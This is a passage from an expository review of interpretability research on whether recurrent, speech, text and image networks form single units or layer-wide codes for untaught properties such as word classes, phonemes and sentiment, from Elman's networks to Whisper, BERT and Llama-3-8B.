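In *boys who Mary chases feed cats*, the verb *feed* has to agree with *boys*, although *Mary chases* stands between them. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) describes a network with 70 hidden units in its recurrent layer, trained on sentences of this kind with a vocabulary of 23 items, including *who* and a full stop. In pilot runs, the network could not learn the task when trained on the full range of sentences from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with 10,000 simple sentences and then used three more sets in which 25%, 50% and 75% of the sentences had relative clauses.

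The trained network predicted a main verb that agreed with the first noun, even when a clause separated them. It also predicted a verb rather than an object after *boys who Mary chases*. *Chases* always needs an object, which comes directly after it in simple sentences, but here *boys* already fills that role.

A clustering tree shows which hidden states are alike, but not how the network gets from one to another in the course of a sentence. For this Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden activity varies most. It takes the list of activations h at every word, subtracts the average h̄, and calculates the covariance matrix

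C = (1/N) Σ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

where N is the number of recordings. The components are the directions v that satisfy Cv = λv, and λ is the variance along v. The direction with the largest λ is the first component. In effect, this is the singular value decomposition of the four-word example, applied to hidden activity instead of a table of next words. Each component can draw on all 70 units, which makes the method suitable for distributed codes.

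The fourth component separated nouns from verbs. The second reflected whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared *boy who boys chase chases boy* with *boys who boys chase chase boy*, neither of which had occurred in training. The states for the two sentences differed along the second component throughout the relative clause and converged after the main verb, when number no longer mattered. The timing suggests that the network used this information to choose the verb, though Elman did not test this by removing the component. Other components reflected how deeply a clause was embedded, but became unreliable after about three levels.

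A network can also keep information that its task does not need. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network on strings from a finite-state grammar, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. The network could learn to recognise the grammar's strings perfectly, and clusters in its hidden activity held information about the whole path through the grammar. Elman remarked that some of the distinctions between paths made no difference to the task.

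### Did the templates supply the classes?

One objection to these experiments is that Elman put the classes into the data himself. Chater and Conkey (1992) supported this objection in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained a similar network on Elman's small grammar and calculated directly from the text how likely each word was to follow every other word. Clustering these probabilities gave a tree very similar to the one from the hidden units. *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language* (2022) reports the same for an artificial language of 40 words, where the word classes formed clear clusters in both the calculated table of next-word probabilities and the table that a network had learned.

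The objection is correct about where the classes come from. Still, any learner needs some trace of them in the data, and the network had to find them without labels. A table of word pairs would have worked just as well for the simplest classes, but it could not have tracked the plural *boys* across a relative clause, so the 1991 network did learn more than such a table holds. Experiments with templates cannot show whether ordinary language, with its ambiguous words and irregular sentences, contains the classes clearly enough for a network to find them.

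In *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, Huebner and Willits (2018) tested this on transcripts of adults talking to children. The transcripts contained about 5.2 million words and were ordered by the children's ages. Ten Elman networks, each with 512 hidden units and a vocabulary of 4,096 words, learned to predict the next word. Before training, their predictions were about as uncertain as if all 4,096 words were equally likely. After training, their predictions on unseen text were as uncertain as a choice among 44 equally likely words.

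The first principal component of the hidden activity accounted for about 18% of its variance and separated nouns from other words. The second, with 13%, had verbs at one end and interjections and imitations of sounds at the other. The third distinguished words about eating from words about playing. Grammatical differences therefore accounted for more of the variance than topic did, in a network whose training text was not generated from templates. Huebner and Willits warn against taking the label "noun" too literally, because the first component is better understood as a word's tendency to follow words like *the* and *my*, or to come before words like *is* and *can*.

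They also used the similarity between two words' averaged activity to judge whether the words belonged to the same category, such as birds, vehicles or days of the week. This was 70% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Recurrent networks with a better memory reached 73.4%, and Skip-gram, a form of word2vec, reached 73.7%. But Skip-gram grouped words differently. Its closest words to *snow* included *white* and *melt*, while those of the recurrent networks were all nouns. This fits the theory that predicting words in order favours grouping by class, while counting neighbours regardless of order favours grouping by topic.

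The result changed little with different random starts. The similarities between words in one of the ten networks correlated at 0.967 with those in another. The same study illustrates the problem with averages. *Helicopter* produced much the same hidden activity at each of its 175 occurrences, but *june* produced distinct groups of patterns because it was both a month and a person's name in this text.

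Researchers have since studied the same question using far larger collections of text. *Word Class Representations Spontaneously Emerge from Successor Representations Trained on Natural Language* (2026) reports word classes in a network trained on 103 million words. The network learned to predict which words would follow at several distances, not just the next one.

### The class of the word to come

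The hidden activity of a next-word predictor may reflect the class of the coming word more clearly than that of the current one. Chater and Conkey found this in their version of Elman's experiment. Nouns and verbs separated poorly when they averaged hidden activity by the current word, but well when they averaged it by the next word. This is possibly because, in Elman's templates, a verb is always followed by a noun, either its object or the start of a new sentence. A noun can be followed by a verb, but if it ends the sentence, another noun follows. The hidden state after a final *boy* must therefore be used to predict the same class of word as the state after *smash*. Their network also predicted less accurately than Elman's, with an error of 0.2 against about 0.05, which may account for part of the poor separation by current word.

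Patrick Krauss, Achim Schilling and their colleagues found grouping by the coming word in a network trained on a novel, as the German university FAU (2025) described in *Study: AI learns grammar rules through reading*. The network read nine words at a time from Daniel Glattauer's *Gut gegen Nordwind*, and had to predict the tenth. The team trained it on the first seven chapters and tested it on the last two. For each test passage they recorded the activity of every layer and labelled it with the class of the tenth word. They measured the separation by

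GDV = (average distance within classes − average distance between classes) / √D

where D is the number of units in the layer, and the activity of each unit has first been put on a common scale. The value is 0 if the classes overlap completely, and −1 indicates very strong separation. In the first layer, the passages showed no grouping by the tenth word's class. In the last layer the grouping was strong. It concerned a word that the network had to predict, however, whereas in a speech recogniser one would look for the class of a word already received.

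Some of the grouping in this experiment may have come from the network's training targets and not from anything it learned from the novel. The network's inputs and targets were lists of 384 numbers, one list per word, from a ready-made tool that had learned them from other text. Such lists tend to be similar for words used in similar ways, and the last layer had to produce the list for the tenth word. Elman's networks, and those of Huebner and Willits, do not have this problem because they started with a separate input for each word.

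### Innate grammar

FAU presents the experiment with the novel as a challenge to universal grammar, the theory, associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, that children are born with grammatical principles and build their first language on them. On some accounts, these principles include the distinction between nouns and verbs. One argument for such theories is that the speech children hear contains too little information to learn grammar from.

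The experiments weaken that argument as it applies to word classes. A general learning procedure with no built-in grammatical categories found them in ordinary speech to children, and it did not need an unrealistic amount of speech. Huebner and Willits divided their text into 256 parts, each about as much as a child hears in a day, although the networks went over each part several times. The novel has only about 40,000 words, but it is poor evidence on this point because the word lists came from a tool trained on other text.

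None of this shows that children learn word classes in the same way. In their work on speech sounds, Elman and Zipser argued against strong claims that such representations must be innate, but they did not claim that people actually learn them, and they noted that the brain may not use back-propagation. The next-word networks received input already divided into words, which children do not. Unlike children, though, the networks had no information about what the words refer to. Elman quotes the psychologist Jay McClelland's comparison of his network's task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

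Word classes are also only part of what universal grammar tries to explain. Elman's 1991 network learned agreement across relative clauses only after he trained it on simple sentences before complex ones. A defender of innate grammar could reply that children may need some built-in preparation too, even if it is not a list of word classes. In Elman's view, a child who silently predicts the next word could learn from failed predictions which sentences are wrong, without being corrected. His network shows that prediction can teach agreement in a small artificial language, but finding out whether children learn it that way would take experiments with children.

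## Recordings from single units in speech networks

Elman and Zipser could look at the six hidden units of their syllable network one by one. A single layer of a modern speech network has hundreds or thousands of units, so researchers need a score to identify which units respond to what. One such score comes from a 2014 neuroscience study in which Nima Mesgarani and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the human superior temporal gyrus, a brain region that processes speech sounds. For each electrode and each phoneme, they counted how many other phonemes produced a significantly weaker response.

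### A selectivity index for phonemes

Magnuson, You and colleagues (2020), in *EARSHOT*, adapted this count to a word-recognition network of the same name, which has 512 hidden units in one recurrent layer. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2020) give the steps. The team played the network short pairs of a consonant and a vowel, in either order. They took the absolute value of each unit's activation, so a strongly negative activation counts as a strong response. They then averaged it over the first 60 milliseconds of all pairs that begin with the same phoneme. This gives one mean response r for each unit and phoneme. A unit's phoneme selectivity index for phoneme i is

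PSI(i) = the number of phonemes k for which r(i) − r(k) > θ

where the threshold θ is 0.15. A unit that responds to /p/ more strongly than to /b/ by 0.24 therefore earns one point for /p/. With 39 English phonemes, the highest possible score is 38.

Suppose a language has only six phonemes, so that the highest score is 5, and one unit responds to them like this:

| Phoneme | Mean response | Score if θ = 0.05 | Score if θ = 0.15 | Score if θ = 0.3 |
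|---|---|---|---|---|
| /p/ | 0.62 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| /t/ | 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| /k/ | 0.44 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| /b/ | 0.38 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| /s/ | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| /a/ | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the lowest threshold, the unit looks like a perfect detector for /p/. At 0.15, it no longer separates /p/ from /t/, and at 0.3, it separates /p/ only from /s/ and /a/.

The threshold also changes how many units count as selective. Magnuson and colleagues left out only the units that scored zero for every phoneme. To be included, a unit therefore needs just one point, which it gets if its strongest and weakest responses differ by more than the threshold. A detector in the ordinary sense has to meet a much harder condition, because its strongest response must exceed the second strongest by that amount. Take the unit above as unit A and add three others:

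| Unit | Strongest response | Second strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

At a threshold of 0.05, all four units count as selective and three of them as detectors. At 0.15, three units are selective and two are detectors, and at 0.3, two are selective and one is a detector.

Magnuson and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.15 because it made the scores about as sparse as those from human electrodes. The brain study had used a significance test, but they did not, because even tiny differences were significant in their network. The main paper gives a different rule, with a threshold of 0.3 and a window of 100 milliseconds. The equations for EARSHOT's units keep every response below 0.76, so the two thresholds are about a fifth and two fifths of the possible range. It is unclear which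 rule produced the published count of 239 selective units out of 512. Under either rule, a selective unit responds clearly more to some phonemes than to others, which does not make it a phoneme detector.

### Training with phoneme labels and with words

Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015), in *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, analysed a network trained to identify the phonemes in recorded speech. They found units in every hidden layer that responded selectively to manner of articulation, which is how a speaker obstructs the air (completely for /p/, partly for /s/), or to place of articulation, which is where the speaker obstructs it (at the lips for /p/, behind the teeth for /t/). This selectivity became clearer in deeper layers. Units that responded to the same feature differed in which examples of it they responded to most, so several units together could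 cover the many ways that feature can sound.

These units are a weak example of tracking an untaught property, because the training labels indirectly contained information about manner and place. The labels identified only phonemes, but each phoneme has a fixed manner and place of articulation. Registering voicing and place also helps a network distinguish /p/ from /b/ and /t/.

EARSHOT is a stronger example because its training used no phoneme labels. The network learned 1,000 words in ten computer-generated voices. The target for each word was a random 10 of the 300 output units, which stood in for the word's meaning. On average, the targets for *cat* and *can* were no more alike than those for *cat* and *dog*, so any grouping of similar sounds in the hidden layer must have come from something other than the targets. Besides the 239 units selective for phonemes, 156 responded selectively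 to features that several phonemes share, such as being nasal.

The network could have got this grouping from the sounds themselves. Its input was a spectrogram, in which /p/ and /t/ already resemble each other more than either resembles /a/, and an untrained network would pass some of that resemblance on to its hidden units. Magnuson and colleagues ruled out chance by comparing the pattern of selectivity with randomly shuffled versions of itself, but they report no comparison with an untrained network, so it is unknown how much of the selectivity came from learning. The network had also partly memorised its training data. It recognised 88% of the recordings it had trained on, 67% of words withheld from training for a familiar voice, and only 33% of words in a voice that was absent from training.

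Magnuson and colleagues also compared EARSHOT with the 2014 brain recordings. Phonemes with similar patterns of selectivity in the network tended to have similar patterns in the brain, with a correlation of 0.607. A table of each phoneme's textbook features correlated slightly better with the brain data, at 0.652. The resemblance between EARSHOT and the brain shows that both respond to the phonetic structure of speech, but they may process speech in different ways.

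A short time window can also make a unit look simpler than it is. About a quarter of EARSHOT's units responded promptly at the start of a phoneme, as the index assumes. Another 35% responded after a delay, and 29% responded in complex patterns over time. Magnuson and colleagues expect that the network recognises words through such combined patterns rather than detectors for single phonemes.

Brodbeck, Hannagan and Magnuson (2025), in *Recurrent neural networks as neuro-computational models of human speech recognition*, found further signs of phonetic structure in EARSHOT's successors, which learned 2,934 words. In one version each word had its own output unit, so again the targets made all words equally different from one another. After training, words that began with the same phonemes had more similar weights from the hidden layer to their output units. In another version the targets were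 ready-made lists of numbers that represented word meanings, and sharing up to four initial phonemes made no difference to how close two words' lists were. The first network had evidently come to arrange words by sound because that suited the task of identifying a word while hearing it.

### Learning from sound alone

EARSHOT was still trained with a label for every word. In *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*, Räsänen, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2016) asked whether a network could learn to separate phonemes with no labels at all. They trained three kinds of network on recordings of many speakers reading American English sentences. One learned from phoneme labels, as in the 2015 study. Another was an autoencoder, which had to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The third was a deep belief network, an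 older design whose layers learn one at a time to model the statistics of their input. They used the narrow layer because naming a phoneme takes less information than describing its exact sound, so compression might favour a code based on phonemes.

In the network trained with labels, deeper layers separated phonemes better, by up to 11%, and became less sensitive to whether the speaker was male or female. The networks trained without labels showed no such trend. In an autoencoder with wider layers, a simple classifier identified 62.4% of phonemes from the first hidden layer and 65.7% from the fourth, but its accuracy in identifying the speaker's gender also rose, from 84.6% to 86.5%. In a deep belief network with 256 units in every layer, phoneme identification fell from 62.0% in the first layer to 54.6% in the fifth. A shorter input window and extra training did not change the outcome.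 Training on a single speaker with a vocabulary of about 80 words did not change it either, so differences between voices cannot be the whole explanation.

The study also measured each unit's mutual information with the phoneme, which is the number of bits by which the unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the phoneme. Even in the labelled network, deeper layers had fewer highly informative units, although they separated phonemes better as a whole. Räsänen and colleagues concluded that these layers use a distributed code, in which each unit helps represent several phonemes.

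This need not conflict with the finding that selectivity became clearer in deeper layers, because a highly selective unit can provide little information about which phoneme is present. If 39 phonemes were equally common, a unit that was on for /p/ and off for all the others would detect /p/ perfectly but provide only 0.17 bits. A unit that separated the 15 vowels from the 24 consonants would provide 0.96 bits. The number of highly informative units would therefore fall if the code became more distributed or if units became more narrowly tuned.

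### Does the training objective explain the difference?

Later models trained without labels do have units for speech sounds. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) describes a search through the wide inner layers of such models for units that were active for one group of phonemes, such as vowels or voiced consonants, and not for the others. The researchers found such units for phoneme groups, and also for the speaker's gender and pitch.

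A difference in training objectives could explain why wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT succeeded. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so copying any detail correctly reduces its error, including pitch, loudness and background noise. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are trained to predict what belongs in a masked stretch of sound. The surrounding words and sounds limit which phonemes can fill the gap, so information about phonemes is useful, while much of the random detail is unpredictable.

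The comparison has several weak points. The 2016 networks were small, processed about an eighth of a second of sound at a time and were trained on 4,620 sentences. Their successors are transformers that use a whole recording as context and were trained on hundreds or thousands of hours of speech. The studies also used different measures. Räsänen and colleagues looked for a rise in selectivity from layer to layer, while the 2024 study tested individual units against a criterion. An autoencoder could contain a few units that meet the criterion without any overall rise in selectivity. Isolating the effect of the training objective would require training the same network on the same recordings once to copy its input and once to fill in gaps, which neither study did.

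*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) compares self-supervised and supervised versions of a general-purpose audio model. In the self-supervised version, many of the same units responded to a speaker's gender in two separate speech collections, although the model was never given gender labels. The supervised version had almost no units that did so in both collections. A network can thus develop units for an untaught property because it had no labels that made other distinctions more useful.

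Räsänen and colleagues suggested that recurrent networks might do better, or that larger units such as words could replace phoneme labels. EARSHOT had both a recurrent layer and word targets. *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* also notes that deep networks can learn phonetic features without phoneme labels if they receive other information, such as the words being spoken or the speaker's identity. Learning these features seems to require a task that depends on phonemes, but not necessarily phoneme labels.

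### The same words with two different tasks

If the task determines what units respond to, two networks trained on the same spoken words should form different units when their tasks differ. Avcu, Hwang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A tale of two lexica* with 883 English words in ten computer-generated voices. One network learned to turn the sound of a word into a description of how to pronounce it, another into a stand-in for its meaning, and a third into both. Each had 512 recurrent hidden units, as in EARSHOT, and correctly identified between 93% and 95% of the recordings, including those it was trained on.

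They used a version of EARSHOT's phoneme index with a threshold of 0.3 and built a similar index for morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. The morpheme index covered 20 English prefixes and suffixes, such as *-ing* and *-ment*, and was calculated from each unit's response over the whole word. They then clustered the phonemes and the morphemes by their scores across all the units.

The phoneme tree from the pronunciation network had a correlation of 0.72 with a standard tree of English phonemes, compared with 0.57 for the meaning network and 0.56 for the combined one. The morpheme scores showed the opposite pattern. In the meaning network, noun-forming suffixes grouped together, though the group also included adjective suffixes. The morphemes formed no sensible groups in the pronunciation network. All the networks received the same spoken suffixes, so the sound of *-ing* or *-ment*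 alone cannot explain the grouping.

A separate test used the activity of the whole hidden layer. Avcu and colleagues clustered the recordings without labels and checked how well the clusters matched known categories, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match:

| Network's task | Type of first sound (7 categories) | Word class (9 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 0.36 | 0.03 |
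| Meaning | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The nine categories included finer distinctions, such as singular and plural nouns. The hidden layers clearly reflected the task. It is less clear whether single units did, because both trees combine the scores of all 512 units, and Avcu and colleagues do not report that any one unit stood for nouns or verbs. All three networks also grouped phonemes reasonably well, presumably because they all received sound. Even the meaning network's errors tended to be words that sounded similar to the correct one.

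The training targets in this experiment also gave the network some information about word class. A list of 1,007 three-word phrases with a gap, such as *__ as a*, stood in for each word's meaning and showed which gaps the word could fill. That is close to a definition of word class by position. Avcu and colleagues also assigned each word its most frequent class and kept only the phrases in which it had that class, so *act* had only phrases in which it is a verb. Two verbs therefore tended to have similar targets from the start. The network had to learn which sounds belonged to which targets, but it did not have to discover from the sounds that verbs belong together.

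### Whisper and sparse autoencoders

*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, a 2023 project, was an early look at single units in a large, widely used speech recogniser. Whisper's smallest version, which has 39 million weights, was played 10,000 two-second clips, and units were labelled by ear from the clips that activated them most. Of the first 50 units in one of the encoder's inner layers, 37 were labelled with a speech sound or a short piece of a word, such as "m", "st" or "the". Two responded to noise, one responded to a microphone being switched on, and ten had no clear label.

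A label based only on the clips that activate a unit most can be wrong, because the unit may also respond to other sounds. One unit seemed to respond to a single sound until the researcher also listened to clips that activated it less and heard *sh*, *ch* and *j*. Another responded to both a hard *c* and a *g*. The sounds in each set are similar, so these units may respond to something the sounds share.

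Larger studies have turned to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large set. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained them on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder for the two models they analysed had 6,144 features. To see whether the features depended on the random starting weights, they trained a second set for HuBERT from a different start. They counted two features as the same if the time steps in which both were active made up more than half of those in which either was. The shares of features with a match were as follows:

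| Test recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Everyday sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

According to the paper's summary, over 50% of features returned when the autoencoder was trained from a new random start. That figure holds for speech in the late layers of HuBERT, but in the first layer almost every feature changed. Only 180 of HuBERT's 6,144 features had a match in Whisper at layer 12, and fewer did in the earlier layers that the team compared. A feature that returns after a new start is more likely to reflect the network than the autoencoder, but it may still be specific to that network.

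Many of the features responded to phonemes. Aparin and colleagues labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the time steps when the feature was active. In the last encoder layer, at least one active feature had the correct label in 92% of time steps for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. The test is lenient because about 50 features are active at once and only one has to be right.

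Another experiment shows how widely such information is spread. Using recordings of people naming letters of the alphabet, the team removed features one at a time, starting with those that best distinguished "A" from the other vowels. A classifier lost almost all ability to recognise "A" after 1,152 features, or 19%, were gone, but it still recognised the other vowels until more than 27% were gone. The paper's claim that erasing a concept takes 19–27% of features rests on this one letter. The gap shows that the vowels are partly separate, but erasing "A" still took more than a thousand features, far more than a single unit. Information about distinctions between two options, such as the speaker's gender, was also widely spread. Between 10 and 150 features were enough to read most of it, but removing it took about 2,000.

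Labels can also enter when the autoencoder is trained. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that sorts features into two groups, one for linguistic information and one for the speaker's identity, emotion and tone of voice. Phoneme recognition guides the linguistic group during training. The method may be useful for controlling a model, but the groups are not evidence that the speech model formed them without being taught.

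### The search for a word-class unit

The closest thing to a word-class unit in these studies is in Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the text. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* labels one unit in the decoder's first block "verbs related to moving things". The nine clips that activated it most included *throw*, *knock*, *shaking*, *brushing* and *swept*. If the label is right, the unit responds to verbs with a particular kind of meaning, and nothing indicates that it would respond to *think* or *belong*. It might also respond to *throw* in *a long throw*, where the word is a noun. The labels are uncertain. A nearby unit labelled "numbers" responded to *8th* and *20th*, but also to *Perth*, which shares only their last two letters.

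No published report appears to describe a single unit in a speech recogniser that responds to nouns, verbs or any other word class as a whole. The single-unit evidence in speech concerns sounds and parts of words, while the evidence for word class comes from whole layers. For example, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* measures word class in all five sizes of Whisper using the combined activity of each layer.

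This may partly be because few researchers have looked for units that track word class. Phoneme indices use isolated syllables, but the class of a word like *run* depends on the sentence it is in. Aparin and colleagues searched their features for phonemes, emotions and types of sound, but not for word classes. A search could also fail because, as the theory suggests, training often puts no pressure on a network to represent a category with a single unit.

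A search for verb units would have to include words that sound the same as nouns and verbs, such as *run*, because a unit that responds to the sound of *-ing* would also show a strong preference for verbs. Researchers would also have to choose the units with one set of words and speakers and test them on another, because some units would meet the criterion by chance. The smaller wav2vec 2.0 has 36,864 inner units, so if one in a thousand met the criterion by chance, the search would find about 37 false verb units.

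## Recordings from single units in text and image networks

Researchers have searched text networks for word-class units more directly than they have searched speech recognisers. They usually find a unit in one of two ways. One is to run many inputs through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate one unit, and look for what the top few have in common. The other is to label every word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on, then rank all the units by how closely their activity follows the labels.

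Reading a unit's top examples can reveal an unexpected property, but it ignores nearly all the inputs. Ranking units can use every input, but it only works for categories that someone has labelled, and the order depends on the measure. Suppose unit A averages 3.0 for nouns and 1.0 for verbs, with a standard deviation of 4 within each class. Unit B averages 0.6 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A ranks first by the difference between the averages. But if the activations within each class follow a bell curve and the classes are equally common, a cut-off halfway between the averages sorts about 60% of words correctly with A and 98% with B.

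### Units labelled from their top examples

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in Linux source code. They used LSTMs, which have memory cells that can hold a value over many steps, and coloured the text by the activity of single cells. One cell was active inside quotation marks. Another cell's activity started high at the beginning of each line and fell until the line ended. Training adjusted the network only for dependencies between characters up to 100 apart, yet the quotation cell stayed active through a passage of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first learn from short passages and then generalize to longer ones.

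Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, searched a similar network with 256 hidden units, trained on English Wikipedia. They recorded the five inputs that activated each unit most and recognised a pattern for about 40 units. One unit peaked at the ends of words, including short words inside longer ones, such as *it* in *its*. Another responded to word beginnings that often continue with a form of *-ion*, such as *concentra* and *recrea*. They did not report a unit for nouns or verbs, although a probe that read the whole hidden layer correctly identified the class of 87% of words. They warned that another network of the same kind might not have a word unit.

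The reliability of a unit's label depends on the examples behind it. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez describe a third unit as responding to closing punctuation, but in all five of its top examples the punctuation follows a year, as in *in 1921.* The unit might instead respond to the ends of dates. They examined the word unit more thoroughly. If it only predicted that a space was coming, its activity should rise and fall with the probability that the network gave to a space, but the correlation across the training text was only 0.08.

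In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed how misleading a unit's top examples can be. BERT is a text transformer trained to fill in missing words. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated unit 221 of its last layer were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

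Like unit 221, most of the units tested had top sentences that shared a pattern. Two people looked at the ten top sentences for each of 25 units, without knowing whether they were seeing top sentences or random ones, and both found a pattern for 20 of the units. They also both found one for 27 of 33 random directions, which combine all 768 units with random weights, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. The patterns were therefore real similarities between sentences, but random directions showed them about as often as single units did. BERT gives similar sentences similar activity, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be alike. Each collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, which is why the pattern changes with the collection.

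Bolukbasi and colleagues also found evidence that some units keep their meaning across collections. For each collection, they split the sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of unit-word pairs. If the order of the groups were random and independent in each collection, this would happen for about one pair in 13 million. The words involved most often included *can*, *is*, *are* and *was*. These activations describe whole sentences, so they show which words a sentence contains, not how BERT represents each word. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise checking every label on several collections, which neither of the character-model studies did for single units.

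### Object detectors and false alarms

In one of the best-known examples of units tracking an untaught property, a network trained to classify scenes developed units that detect objects. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 kinds of place, such as bedroom or art gallery. The labels did not mention objects. For each unit, the team took the 60 images that activated it most, cut out the parts it responded to, and asked online workers to name what those parts had in common. The team accepted a name if it fitted more than 75% of the images. Of the 256 units in the last layer of image filters, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, while 115 did not detect any object.

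The units were also what one would expect if the task had shaped them. The number of units that detected each type of object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best clue to the type of scene (0.84) than with how common the object was (0.54). A bed helps to identify a bedroom, so a network that has to recognise bedrooms benefits from detecting beds, even though nobody labels them.

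Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that a score based on a unit's top 60 images is a poor guide to how it responds to the rest. They tested AlexNet, a network trained to name objects, on more than 700,000 photographs that it had classified correctly. One unit had 59 Monarch butterflies among its top 60 images, so it would count as a butterfly detector by the 75% rule. But the other 1,182 Monarchs in the collection fell below the threshold set by those 60 images, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. When the threshold was low enough to include most of the Monarchs, over 99% of the images above it showed something else. In the three layers they examined, no unit came close to separating one category from all the others.

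That failure is partly due to the rarity of Monarchs, which made up only about 0.17% of the photographs. Even a unit that stayed inactive for 99% of the other images would produce around 7,200 false alarms and at most 1,241 hits. Gale and colleagues grant that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. They accept that the unit responds to some feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other images, and they cite an experiment in which removing highly selective units harmed recognition of the matching category more than recognition of others. Zhou and colleagues also went beyond the top 60 by comparing their units with photographs in which people had outlined every object, and many units located their objects well.

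Nouns are far more common than Monarchs, so a noun unit's false alarms are less likely to outnumber its correct responses. The greater risk is that the unit misses many nouns. If the 60 words that activate it most strongly are all nouns, it might still respond only to the names of towns, and those 60 words would not show that it does not respond to *table* and *beauty*.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reports a hidden unit that separates positive from negative reviews well. The unit belongs to a recurrent network of 4,096 units that learned to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without being told which were favourable. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the network's activity to separate positive from negative reviews, and noticed that one unit contributed far more than the rest.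 A single threshold on that unit correctly sorted 92.30% of film reviews from IMDB, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. This score counts both misses and false alarms as errors, and the film reviews came from a different source than the training text.

Radford and colleagues also fixed this unit's value while the network wrote reviews. At +1 the reviews were favourable, and at −1 they were mostly unfavourable. Few other units have such complete evidence for an untaught property. It is unclear, though, why one unit should represent a review's tone almost alone when word class appears to be spread over many.

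### Word-class units in Llama-3-8B

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler report the most detailed search for units linked to the main word classes. They examined Llama-3-8B, a text model from Meta with 32 layers, each with 14,336 feed-forward units. They gave it the beginnings of sentences from the British National Corpus and labelled each one with the class of the next word (noun, verb, adjective or adverb). As in the earlier experiments where hidden activity depended on the coming word, the labels describe a word the model has yet to predict, so a unit linked to nouns may be active after *the* and inactive at the noun itself.

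The researchers kept only beginnings that left little doubt about the class of the next word. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote ten continuations of each beginning, and all ten had to start with the same class of word as the original continuation. The final set had 2,000 beginnings before nouns, 2,000 before verbs, 500 before adjectives and 300 before adverbs. The researchers used half of the set to find the units and the other half to test them.

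The search had three steps:

1. For each beginning, they estimated how much every unit contributed to the model's prediction. This score multiplies the unit's activation by the average rate at which the prediction's probability changes as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. They kept the top 5% of units in each layer, about 700.
2. For each word class, they kept the 100 units in each layer that most often made the top 5%. One unit can be on the lists of several classes, so this left between 150 and 246 units per layer.
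3. They used a chi-squared test to remove units that were equally common for all classes.

The test compares how often a unit made the top 5% for each class (O) with how often it would have done so if class made no difference (E):

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

They kept units with a total above 7.81, which, with four classes, has less than a 5% chance of arising at random. This left 5,228 units, or 1.1% of the units in the feed-forward parts. The reported candidate counts for each layer add up to 6,623, so about four fifths passed. Roughly 330 would have passed by chance alone.

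A unit can pass the χ² test with only a weak preference for one word class, so passing does not make it a detector. The first half of the data had 1,000 nouns, 1,000 verbs, 250 adjectives and 150 adverbs. Suppose a unit was in the top 5% for importance before 285 nouns, 215 verbs, 62 adjectives and 38 adverbs. The expected numbers are 250, 250, 62.5 and 37.5, so χ² is about 9.8 and the unit passes. Yet it was important before only 28.5% of the nouns, compared with 21.5% of the verbs. Saki Norouzi and colleagues show that in one layer, some selected units belonged to a single class and others were shared between classes.

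They then trained a classifier for each layer to identify the class of the next word from the selected units. The classifiers were right 84% of the time on average, compared with about 42% for always answering "noun". Accuracy was above 70% in the first layer and highest in the later layers, with 90 or 91% in the last layer, depending on the type of classifier.

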